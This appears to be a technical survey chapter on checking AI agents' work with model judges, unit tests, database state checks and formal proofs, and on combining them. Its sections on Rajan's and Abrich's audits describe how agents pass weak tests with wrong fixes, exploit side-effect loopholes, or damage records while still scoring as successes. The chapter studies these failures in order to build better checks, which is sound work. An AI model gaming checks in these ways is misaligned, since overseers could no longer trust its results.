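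To turn scores into wins, they rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 and calculate:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

This works for ranking, but P is a poor estimate of the chance that one attempt is better than the other. P is only 0.73 even when one attempt gets the highest possible score and the other gets the lowest.

An orchestrator could also use such scores to monitor a sub-agent that is still working. The correlation between the score and the number of steps completed was 0.85 on successful runs and 0.77 on failed runs, so a rising score is only weak evidence that a run is going well.

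### Judges made of several models

Calling the same judge repeatedly with the same evidence reduces random variation, but a different kind of check can find errors that repetition would miss. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds a judge for mathematics from two agents. The forward agent starts from the problem statement and tests whether each step of the solution justifies the next. The backward agent starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets every condition in the problem, which can expose a solution whose reasoning seems sound but ignores a constraint. Each agent plans its checks and carries them out, running Python code when it needs a calculation, then outputs "True" or "False". Its score is the probability of "True", and the system combines the two agents' scores.

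Zhang and colleagues then trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to play both roles. They fine-tuned it on 15,000 checking trajectories that had reached the right verdict, and continued with GRPO on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. To test it, they had it pick the best of 128 solutions to each problem. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, its picks were right 79.0% of the time. The figure was 72.4% for a text-only judge of the same size and model family, and 55.4% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. On the easier school problems of GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores each step separately did better, at 95.4% against 93.3%.

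*ReFeR* (Narsupalli, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) arranges judges in a hierarchy modelled on academic peer review. Three small models each read the answer and write a comment and a score. A larger model, the "area chair", then reads the answer and all three reviews and gives the final score. The chair responds once in the Lite version and 20 times in the Turbo version, which averages the scores.

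They compared the scores with human ratings of 360 chatbot replies, using rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge ranks the replies in the same order as people do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The best of the small models reached 0.563 alone, Lite reached 0.579 and Turbo reached 0.628. The hierarchy added little over its best member, and most of the improvement came from the chair's extra responses, at almost eight times the cost. With a weaker chair, Qwen1.5-72B, the hierarchy scored 0.555, better than Qwen alone but slightly worse than the best reviewer. The chair also depended heavily on its reviewers, and was right in only 2% of the cases where all three were wrong. In a later version of the paper, Narsupalli and colleagues put Lite's computing cost at about a twelfth to a fourteenth of that of earlier methods, so its advantage is more in cost than in accuracy.

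Another option is to let several judges vote. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry as much information as this many independent judges:

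n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on two similar datasets the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The average judge was right only 67.5% of the time, so a developer who doesn't know which judge is best would do better with a vote than by picking a judge at random.

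Unanimity was weaker evidence of a correct label than it appears. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Kohli defined the correct label as the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the labels counted as errors are defensible. But the judges also remained highly correlated on a task of choosing the better of two responses, where the nine together were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

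### How often judges are right

Pan and colleagues tested 12 judges on disputed rubric items and found balanced accuracies from 55.65%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 84.81%, for OpenAI's o3. Gupta and Joshi report this range as covering 18 judges, but that is the total for the hard and easy sets together. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set but 56.0% on the hard set, only slightly better than approving everything.

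The hard set is deliberately unrepresentative. Pan and colleagues started with 20,685 criteria and kept those on which four judges disagreed. If the four agreed after a closer look, the item went into the easy set. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed the arguments on the remaining items, and the 1,452 on which they agreed became the hard set. That is about 7% of the original pool, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary items should be much higher. o3's top score may be inflated because o3 helped set the labels used to grade it, although DeepSeek-R1 also helped and ranked only fifth. Most judges had trouble with certain criteria, such as whether a response stayed in a role, kept to a topic or followed a required structure. A program could check some of the structural criteria.

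Judges also become less useful as the models they judge improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 models judge solutions written by all 15, without showing it the correct answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Every solver was given the same problems, so the drop does not come from stronger models failing only on harder problems. Weak models tend to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model is more likely to make one mistake early and reason consistently from it, so its wrong solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with nearly all their judges, and also on science questions and logical reasoning.

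When strong models wrote the solutions, GPT-4o, the stronger judge, improved the results little more than a 7-billion-parameter model did. Harder problems also led judges to reject more correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report from the same experiments that judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Judges tend to write their own solution and compare it with the one under review, so they may reject a right answer because their own is wrong.

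An average error rate can hide whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, one language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A trained reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

### Consistent or correct

A model judge can be consistently wrong. Rerunning it at a setting that removes randomness confirms only that its verdict is repeatable. Averaging many runs cancels out random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place.

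Preference for the first or second position is the easiest to test, because the tester can swap the answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, do this with 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. A judge earns a point if it picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. If it changes its choice with the order, it earns nothing. Four imaginary judges that never declare ties show how this separates consistency from correctness:

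| How the judge chooses | Same choice in both orders | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first answer | Never | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | Half the time | 25% |
| Tosses a coin once per pair and sticks to it | Always | 50% |
| Always finds the right answer | Always | 100% |

Kalra and Tang reproduce results in which GPT-4o scored 56.6%, GPT-4o mini 50.0% and Claude 3 Haiku 33.1%. A judge can score below 50% because its verdicts change with the order of the answers or because it picks polished wrong answers, and the total score doesn't show how much each contributed. Kalra and Tang raised GPT-4o's score to 63.6% by using four model calls to generate arguments for and against the answers and a fifth to decide. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 75.4% without this method. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current judges would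 do.

Length bias is harder to isolate because a longer answer may be more complete. A fair test needs pairs of answers in which the longer one is no better. Agreement with human raters does not rule out the bias, because people under time pressure may also favour longer or more plausible-sounding answers, as Tan and colleagues point out. A judge with the same preference would look accurate when measured against crowd ratings. JudgeBench avoids this problem by grading judges against objectively correct answers.

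Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour text from its own model, creates a similar difficulty. Tan and colleagues generate both answers in a pair with the same model, GPT-4o, so recognizing its own style can't affect a judge's score. This also makes the two answers more alike in tone. However, the method selects questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, so the test may be unusually hard for GPT-4o as a judge. A developer can measure self-preference in a team of agents by having two models judge their own and each other's work, then comparing their verdicts with correct ones supplied by experts.

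### Calibrating a judge against experts

Developers calibrate a judge by comparing its verdicts on a sample of work with those of people who know the task. Pan and colleagues did this with 160 rubric items. Two people labelled each item independently and then discussed their disagreements. The final human labels matched the automatic ones 85.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge that scores 85% against such labels may therefore be about as accurate as anyone can establish with those labels.

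On a separate set of 506 human-labelled items in the same study, four strong judges were right 96.6% of the time when they agreed. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time. Adding two models to review the arguments, and dropping items on which those two disagreed, raised this to 85.4%. These results suggest that experts can concentrate on disputed items, but Kohli's result is a reason to check a sample of unanimous ones too.

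The right measure of agreement between a model judge and human graders depends on how the judge's scores are used. Rank correlation, which Narsupalli and colleagues report, is enough for choosing the best of several answers. But if work passes or fails at a fixed cut-off, the distance between the judge's scores and the human scores matters, because a judge that ranked every answer correctly but scored each one two points too high would have a perfect rank correlation and still pass bad work. Kwok and colleagues applied their method to a trained robotics judge and reduced its average distance from human scores from 1.11 points to 0.72.

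Once experts have measured a judge's errors, developers can correct the overall pass rate it reports. If the judge accepts a share g of good work and a share b of bad work, the true share of good work is:

(reported pass rate − b) / (g − b)

Suppose 80% of an agent's work is good, and the judge accepts 90% of good work and 32% of bad work, catching the other 68%. The reported pass rate will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 78.4%. From this and the judge's two acceptance rates, the formula recovers the true 80%, but it can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

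The correction also stops being accurate when the agent changes. If the developers switch to a stronger model and the judge catches only 17% of its errors, as in the example from Zhou and colleagues, the judge will accept 83% of bad work. Even if only 80% of the new agent's work is still good, the reported pass rate will rise to 88.6%, and the old correction will raise the estimate to 98%.

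## How verification functions are written and tested

A model judge's error rates can change whenever the agent changes. A verification function can also fail on new kinds of work, but because it is ordinary code, a developer can read its rules, run it on examples with known verdicts and correct the line that causes an error. However, it checks only the requirements that someone thought to include.

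| Kind of function | What it reads | What it returns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer comparison | A final answer and a reference answer | Match or no match | The reasoning, and correct answers in forms its rules don't cover |
| Unit tests | The results of running code on chosen inputs | Pass or fail for each test | How the code behaves on other inputs |
| State check | The records an agent leaves behind, ideally with a copy from before it started | Pass, fail or a partial score | The conversation, and any records outside the comparison |
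| Text constraint | The characters of a reply | Pass or fail | Whether the reply is true |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof of it | Accepted or rejected | Whether the statement matches the intended problem |

### Comparing answers

An answer comparison extracts the final answer from a longer response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four configurations used for mathematics. One of them first looks for identical text, then for numbers within one part in 10,000 of each other, and finally uses algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal.

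Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a false negative, so nobody has to label the results by hand.

| Program | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
| Three-step comparison | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (mathematical markup) | 79.9% |
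| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% |

The figures cover only the kinds of rewriting that each program is designed to handle. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain setting, which should make much of the problem easy to fix. The three-step comparison never rejected an equivalent answer. Its failures, 12.7% of cases, were crashes or missing verdicts, which need a different fix.

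The three-step comparison also produced false positives for large numbers. Once the reference reached 10,000, it accepted every answer that was off by one, because its tolerance was one part in 10,000. On a refund of $54.04, the same tolerance allows an error of only half a cent, so a developer who tested it only on small amounts would never notice the fault.

Models don't produce Xin's rewrites at equal rates, so the percentages are not error rates on real work. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based programs on actual responses from a reasoning model. They measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the program accepts. On general science questions, precision was at least 0.98, but recall was 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, so the strictest program rejected 65 of every 100 correct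 answers. On mathematics, recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. A typical error was rejecting "45°" because the reference answer gave the same angle as π/4. Recall fell as the models answering the questions got stronger, because stronger models could solve more complex problems, whose answers the rules handled badly.

The type of answer matters just as much. In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,000 human-labelled answers, Math-Verify gave the right verdict on 83.6% of numbers and 72.0% of algebraic expressions, but on only 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of free text. Half the answers of each type are correct, so a program that rejected everything would score 50%. The two scores below that may mean that answers on which Math-Verify returned no verdict were counted as errors. GPT-4o, acting as a judge with the same reference answers, scored at least 90% on all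 four types.

### Running unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an agent writes a shop's function for calculating refunds, and every test uses an order for a single item. A function that ignores quantities will pass all the tests but refund too little when a customer returns two of the same item.

More tests catch more of these errors. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. Only about half of those programs were wrong when inspected, so the extended tests also had errors.

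In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models write wrong fixes for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then compared every fix that passed the tests with the reference fix by running both. On 22.4% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. Some of these differences are harmless, and Sonnet 5.5's fixes differed from the reference on an input mentioned in the bug report for only 21.8% of tasks. The attacking model could also read the first 30 lines of the reference fix. When Rajan removed them, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

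Agents exploit weak tests less often when they are only trying to fix the bug. Rajan examined 873 passing fixes that differed from the reference, all from data used to train a coding agent, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. Among 1,344 passing fixes from leading models on a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, the figure was 0.9%. Both figures are probably too low, because the review counted only errors that showed up when the code ran on a few probe inputs. Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

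### Checking what changed

A state check for the refund has to establish that the required change happened and that nothing else did. Software engineers call these the postcondition and the frame condition. Suppose the shop's return tool marks the order and adds one row to a table of refunds. The check compares the database before and after the attempt, with amounts in cents to avoid rounding errors:

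```
function check_refund(before, after):
    changes = list every row added, deleted or updated
    remove row numbers and timestamps from changes

    expected = [
        UPDATE orders:  Mei's order, status = "return requested"
        ADD to refunds: Mei's order, water bottle,
                        5404 cents, Mei's credit card
    ]

    for each item in expected:
        if changes does not contain item exactly once:
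            return FAIL     # missing, wrong or repeated

    if changes is longer than expected:
        return FAIL         # something else changed

    return PASS
```

A weaker version looks only for the required result:

```
function weak_check(after):
    if Mei's order has status "return requested"
       and refunds contains a row for Mei's order, water bottle,
           5404 cents, Mei's credit card:
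        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

| What the agent did | Weak check | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Issued one refund to the right card | Pass | Pass |
| Issued one refund to the wrong card | Fail | Fail |
| Issued the same refund twice | Pass | Fail |
| Issued one refund and overwrote Mei's address | Pass | Fail |
| Issued one refund without asking Mei to confirm | Pass | Pass |

If the tool responds slowly, an agent might retry and issue the refund twice. The weak check finds a matching row and passes the attempt, although the shop has paid out $108.08 in total. The full check has to keep the changes as a list rather than a set, because the two refunds look identical without their row numbers and timestamps, and a set would keep only one of them.

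AppWorld, a widely used benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, contains almost the same mistake. One task is to send payment requests to three coworkers who owe money for a dinner. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, found that the task's tests accept a run that sends one of the requests twice, because they match requests to coworkers by name, which merges the duplicate with the original. Abrich repeated the last database-changing call in correct runs of 48 tasks. The repeated call added records in 15 of these runs, and the tests accepted six of the 15. Adding one line to count the new records fixed the tests for all six without making them reject any correct run. Agents also send duplicate requests unprompted, as they did in 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baseline results.

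WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a browser, uses a script in the web page to raise a flag if the agent alters a field outside the task. However, submitting the form loads a new page, which clears the flag. When Abrich ran the check once after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in a field nobody asked for. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checks' code, so these counts show that the loopholes exist but not how common they are.

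*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a case where the agents caused the damage themselves. On one task, 20 runs by three models damaged records, but the benchmark's own check scored 18 of those runs as successes because it read only the fields that the goal mentioned. In those 18 runs, the agents had left the status field alone and edited others, such as the description and the closing notes.

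Newer benchmarks check the whole state. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), each condition specifies a type of change, a table, the required values and an expected count. Any change not covered by a condition reduces the score to zero. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records with a correct final state in all 507 of its tasks, so it also detects duplicate records. In 30 of those tasks, it also uses a rubric to check for something the agent must tell the user.

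The full check is easier to break than the weak one. If the shop later starts recording every return in an activity log, the check will fail every correct refund until someone adds the log entry to the expected changes. If the developer instead excludes the whole log from the check, it will miss any damage to the log.

Checks on websites also need to distinguish a choice the agent has saved from one it has only selected. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on page components such as menus and tables, and the agent must press a component's "Apply" or "Save" button if it has one. Each task also lists wrong results that are close to the right one, such as applying the correct filter to a neighbouring table.

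### Checking text with rules

A program can test whether a reply is under 100 words, follows a required format or contains a particular string. These tests are fast, but they capture little of a reply's meaning. For example, τ-bench's search for "54.04" would accept the reply "Sorry, we can't refund your $54.04."

Checking a reply for a short string can be unreliable. In one task from *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, by Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), an agent filters a pet-adoption site to show cats and reports the number of results. The check requires the reply to include "2". If the program searches for that character anywhere in the reply, "12 cats" also passes. Requiring the reply to be exactly "2" removes this false positive but rejects "two cats". A developer can avoid both errors by having the agent return the number in a separate field, but then the check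 doesn't cover the message a customer would read.

### Checking a formal proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A user writes a theorem as a formal statement, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of its proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's rules and whatever axioms the proof uses. This is a much stronger guarantee than unit tests give, because it covers every possible input. But it applies only to the formal statement, which a person or a model has to translate from the original problem.

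Suppose the shop wants a proof that it never refunds more than a customer paid. Someone writes the requirement as "the amount paid minus the amount refunded is never below zero", with both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 50 − 80 equals 0, and the requirement is true whatever the shop does. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of it, but the shop could still refund $80 on a $50 order.

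Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for errors of this kind in 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems. Their programs produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked proof of the fault. The versions overlap and many warnings may be harmless, so the total is not an error rate.

Mistranslation can make a problem impossible or too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave 20 statements with proven faults to two theorem-proving models, which solved none. After the statements were corrected, one model solved three and the other solved two. One statement is too easy because it asks for a proof of an inequality but leaves out the original question of when the two sides are equal. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof for a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection because the translated version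 was weaker than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation before then.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Until version 4.20.0 fixed it, a bug in Lean let one command report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A problem file can also contain an axiom that assumes the result to be proved, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend listing the axioms each proof depends on before accepting it.

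### Checks written by language models

Developers who need thousands of training tasks can't write each check by hand. VeriEnv, built by Chae and colleagues, uses language models to write the tasks and their checks together. A coding agent first uses screenshots to recreate a real website with working pages, a database and Python commands that read the database directly. A model then proposes a task and writes a validation program for it.

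One task asks for the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and its price. The validation program searches the database, sorts the listings by price and returns the cheapest. If it runs successfully, the task can be done on this site. An agent then passes the check if its reply contains the name and price that the program returned.

Running the validation program guards against impossible tasks, but it doesn't catch tasks the model has misread. If the model had sorted the listings from most to least expensive, the program would have run without an error, and the check would have rewarded the wrong apartment. The program also reads the database directly, while the agent must find the answer through the web pages. Four graduate students reviewed a sample of about 30 tasks and found that an agent could carry out 90% of them and that 76% of the checks were correct. The most common fault was an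 outdated answer key, which occurred when resetting a site filled its database with different random data. Rerunning the validation program detects this.

The full set has 7,400 tasks on 149 sites. Each site and its tasks took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 to build. Chae and colleagues fine-tuned two small models only on trajectories that passed the checks. On WebArena-Lite, a test on five other websites, the success rate of Qwen3-4B rose from 7.9% to 13.9% and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 3.0% to 12.7%. Although about a quarter of the checks were wrong, they were evidently good enough to select useful training examples.

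Models are less reliable when they write tests to catch a particular error. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would block known wrong fixes, then ran each test on the correct reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. The faulty tests Rajan examined had ordinary bugs, such as importing a module from the wrong place or checking for the opposite of the documented behavior. Adding these tests without first running them on the reference fix would have replaced false positives, where wrong fixes pass, with false negatives, where correct fixes fail.

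### Turning a judge into programs

Programs can also choose the better of two responses, where the answer is less definite than in VeriEnv's tasks. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), Huang, Qiu and Sala describe PAJAMA, a system in which a language model writes its way of judging as code so that it doesn't have to read every response.

The model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes 80 short Python programs based on ten rubrics. One program estimates a response's coherence by measuring how much the vocabulary shifts between its parts, and subtracts points for contradictions and cut-off endings. PAJAMA rescales each program's scores to lie between 0 and 1. A program votes for the higher-scoring of two responses if the gap between their scores exceeds its threshold, and otherwise abstains. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, it votes for the first response with a threshold of 0.1 but abstains with a threshold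 of 0.3. PAJAMA uses 500 labelled examples to set the thresholds, discard programs that do worse than chance, and select the best of the rest, keeping fewer than twenty. It then combines their votes, giving more weight to the programs it estimates to be more accurate. If the result is close to even, or every program abstains, PAJAMA can send the pair to a language-model judge.

On five sets of preference data, the programs alone chose the preferred response 78.11% of the time on average, compared with 85.72% for GPT-5 Thinking. They matched OLMo-2-13B, a mid-sized open model, and ran about 47 times as fast. Sending uncertain pairs to the smaller OLMo-2-7B was 5.0 points more accurate than using that model alone, and 2.9 times as fast.

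Writing the programs is a one-time expense, and judging each pair with them adds no model charge. *Codifying the Judge* gives the saving as 50 times in one place and two orders of magnitude in another. The programs can also label data for training a reward model. On RewardBench, a standard test, a reward model trained on their labels did better than one trained on a commercial model's labels.

Most of these programs measure text features that tend to accompany good answers. A program could test whether a reply to Mei mentions an amount and a next step, but it could not check whether either was right without access to the shop's records. PAJAMA is therefore a cheap substitute for a judge's general preferences, but it cannot replace the refund check.

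### Testing a check

A developer can test a check by running it on results with known verdicts. For the refund, a small set might include:

| Test case | Correct verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The database before the agent starts | Fail | The check passes without any work |
| The reference solution | Pass | The expected changes are wrong |
| A correct refund after a failed first call | Pass | The check demands one exact route |
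| A refund to the wrong card | Fail | The check ignores a required value |
| Two identical refunds | Fail | The check doesn't count |
| A correct refund and a changed address | Fail | The check ignores side effects |
| A correct refund for another customer | Fail | The check isn't specific to the task |

*Davinci-Tool* (2026), a system for generating tool-use tasks, evaluates each task's target conditions on the starting database and revises any that are already true. Abrich tested whether checks were specific by grading each correct run with the check for a task that differed in only one value. The checks rejected all 118 runs.

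The known bad results used to test a check must actually be bad. Repeating a tool call doesn't always make a result bad, and in 33 of Abrich's 48 AppWorld tasks the repeat added no new record. Abrich therefore inspected the final state separately before counting an accepted run as a false positive. Xin's rewritten answers don't need this inspection because their correct verdicts are known from how Xin made them. Running a check on these answers also shows how often it returns no verdict. A developer should count those cases separately, because a program that crashes on every wrong answer accepts none of them, but this isn't evidence that it can recognize a wrong answer.

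A test meant to block a wrong fix must be run on both the reference fix, which it should pass, and the wrong fix, which it should fail. Rajan compared running tests this way with asking a model judge whether they worked. In one run, the judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight faulty tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Even after Rajan discarded tests that failed the reference fix, 16 of the 42 judge-endorsed tests that gave a clear result when run also passed the wrong fix. Rajan later ran tests to confirm that they worked for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in training data.

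Developers can also test a check by corrupting a correct output and seeing whether the check rejects it. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan scaled the reference results, added noise, shuffled rows or deleted values, and ran 780 altered versions through the tasks' own checks. Five checks accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them tested only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so it accepted tables that lacked the locations the task required. Models that Rajan had set to attack these tasks had found none of the five faults.

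A small test set can't rule out rare errors. A check that wrongly accepts 9.5% of bad results has about a 5% chance of rejecting all 30 in a random sample (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 30 bad results is compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

After changing a check, the developer has to run it on good work again, preferably work by real agents that approached the task in different ways. Abrich did this with 17 old agent runs on the repaired AppWorld tasks. The original tests had passed 13, and the repaired ones passed the same 13. In one of those 13 runs, the agent had been asked only to add songs to a queue but had also started playing music, which neither version of the tests detected.

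## Combining code checks with a judge

A judge reading the trajectory might have noticed the music that the AppWorld tests missed. It might also have overlooked the duplicate payment request that the repaired tests catch. Because code and judges tend to miss different things, many developers use both and combine the results in one of these ways:

| Rule | How it works |
|---|---|
| Both must accept | Work passes only if the code and the judge both accept it |
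| Either may accept | Work passes if the code accepts it, the judge accepts it, or both do |
| Judge on appeal | The code runs first, and the judge reads only what the code rejects |
| Code as evidence | The judge reads the code's results and gives the only verdict |
| Code sets the band | The code puts the work in a high or low range of scores, and a learned score ranks it within that range |

Requiring both the code check and the judge to pass the work makes sense when they test different things. For Mei Davis's refund, the database comparison checks the payment and the judge checks whether she consented. If a pass from either were enough, a refund to the wrong card could pass because the conversation was courteous. Accepting a pass from either makes more sense when both test the same thing and one of them often rejects good work, as some answer-comparison programs do.

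### Requiring both, or accepting either

Suppose the code and the judge both test whether an answer is correct. The code accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones. The judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is mistaken about the same answer.

If the code check and the judge must both accept an answer, a bad answer passes 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of the time. A good answer passes 0.85 × 0.95 = 80.75% of the time, so the rule rejects about 19% of good answers.

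If an answer passes when either the code check or the judge accepts it, a bad answer fails only when both reject it. Together they reject 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of bad answers, so 24% pass. They also both reject 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75% of good answers.

The effect on a training set depends on how often the agent succeeds. With 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are good, the rules give:

| Rule | Good attempts accepted | Bad attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are good |
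|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 170 | 40 | 81% |
| Judge alone | 190 | 160 | 54% |
| Both must accept | 162 | 8 | 95% |
| Either may accept | 199 | 192 | 51% |

A developer with plenty of attempts to filter would probably require each one to pass both the code check and the judge, since losing 38 good examples matters less than admitting 192 bad ones. If the agent improved until 800 of the 1,000 attempts were good, accepting those that passed either check would let through 794 good attempts and only 48 bad ones.

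### When the errors overlap

Errors are rarely independent. A program and a judge that use the same wrong answer key will make the same mistake. So may a program and a judge that come from the same model, if the model misread the task when it wrote the program. The table shows the share of bad work accepted, followed by the share of good work rejected, for three degrees of overlap:

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Complete overlap |
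|---|---|---|---|
| Both must accept | 1.0% / 19.3% | 2.7% / 17.7% | 5% / 15% |
| Either may accept | 24.0% / 0.8% | 22.3% / 2.3% | 20% / 5% |

Even a modest correlation between the two checkers' errors nearly triples the amount of bad work that passes both. If the errors overlap completely, every bad answer that passes the code check also passes the judge. Requiring both checks then gives the same error rates as the code check alone, and accepting either gives the same rates as the judge alone. Running both costs more without improving on the better single checker.

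When the two checkers reject the same answers, requiring an answer to pass both rejects less good work, and accepting an answer that passes either one lets through less bad work.

A developer can measure how much the two checks' errors overlap by running both on known bad results. Out of 200 bad results, about two would pass both checks if the errors were independent, and ten would pass if the errors overlapped completely.

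### Asking the judge only about rejections

If the judge reads only the attempts the code rejects, the final verdicts are the same as if it read everything and either could accept, because the code's acceptances stand anyway. The judge has fewer attempts to read, 790 of the 1,000 in the example with 200 good attempts. If it instead reads only the attempts the code accepts, the verdicts are the same as if both had to accept, and it reads 210.

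TinyV, which Zhangchen Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the first arrangement for mathematics. A rule-based program compares the policy's answer with the reference, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecks the answers it rejects. The second check is needed because the program rejects many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the errors were most often caused by language, formatting or notation. Using TinyV during training raised the policy's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and the time per training step by 6%. A similar two-stage check raised the score by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

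Gupta and Joshi also point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, and this rate matters a great deal. Suppose the judge in the worked example reviewed 1,000 rejected answers, of which 385 were correct. It would accept 366 of the correct answers and 123 of the wrong ones, so a quarter of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

### Ranking within a band

TinyV lets a model overturn the code's rejections. HERO, another reward for mathematics training, keeps the code's verdicts and uses a learned score only to distinguish between solutions that received the same verdict.

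Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (*Hybrid Reinforcement*, 2025) designed HERO after testing both kinds of check on 750 solutions to problems whose answers are hard to compare. The best program accepted no wrong solutions but rejected 32% of the correct ones. A neural reward model with a lenient cut-off rejected only 8% of correct solutions but accepted 46% of wrong ones.

HERO runs the program on every solution in a group and also gets a score for each from the reward model. It then rescales the scores separately for accepted and rejected solutions:

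Reward if the code rejects = −α + 2αu

Reward if the code accepts = (1 − β) + 2βu

Here u runs from 0, for the lowest-scoring solution with that verdict, to 1, for the highest. The numbers α and β set the width of the bands. Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and to 0.1 for the others. With 0.05, a group of five might look like this:

| Code's verdict | Reward model's score | Final reward |
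|---|---|---|
| Accept | 7 | 1.05 |
| Accept | 3 | 0.95 |
| Reject | 5 | 0.05 |
| Reject | 2 | 0.00 |
| Reject | −1 | −0.05 |

The reward model prefers the first rejected solution to the second accepted one, but the bands keep it far below.

The bands also let GRPO learn from groups in which the code rejects every solution, because HERO still gives those solutions different rewards between −0.05 and 0.05. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns these small differences into advantages as large as those in a mixed group. So when the code accepts or rejects every solution, the learned score alone determines the update, however narrow the band. But in 13.7% of the groups Tao and colleagues examined from one training step, the reward model that produces this score separated accepted from rejected solutions about as well as chance.

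They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems at a time and tested it on four sets of problems that a program can grade and two that need a judge. Each cell gives the average accuracy on the first kind and then on the second:

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Code alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
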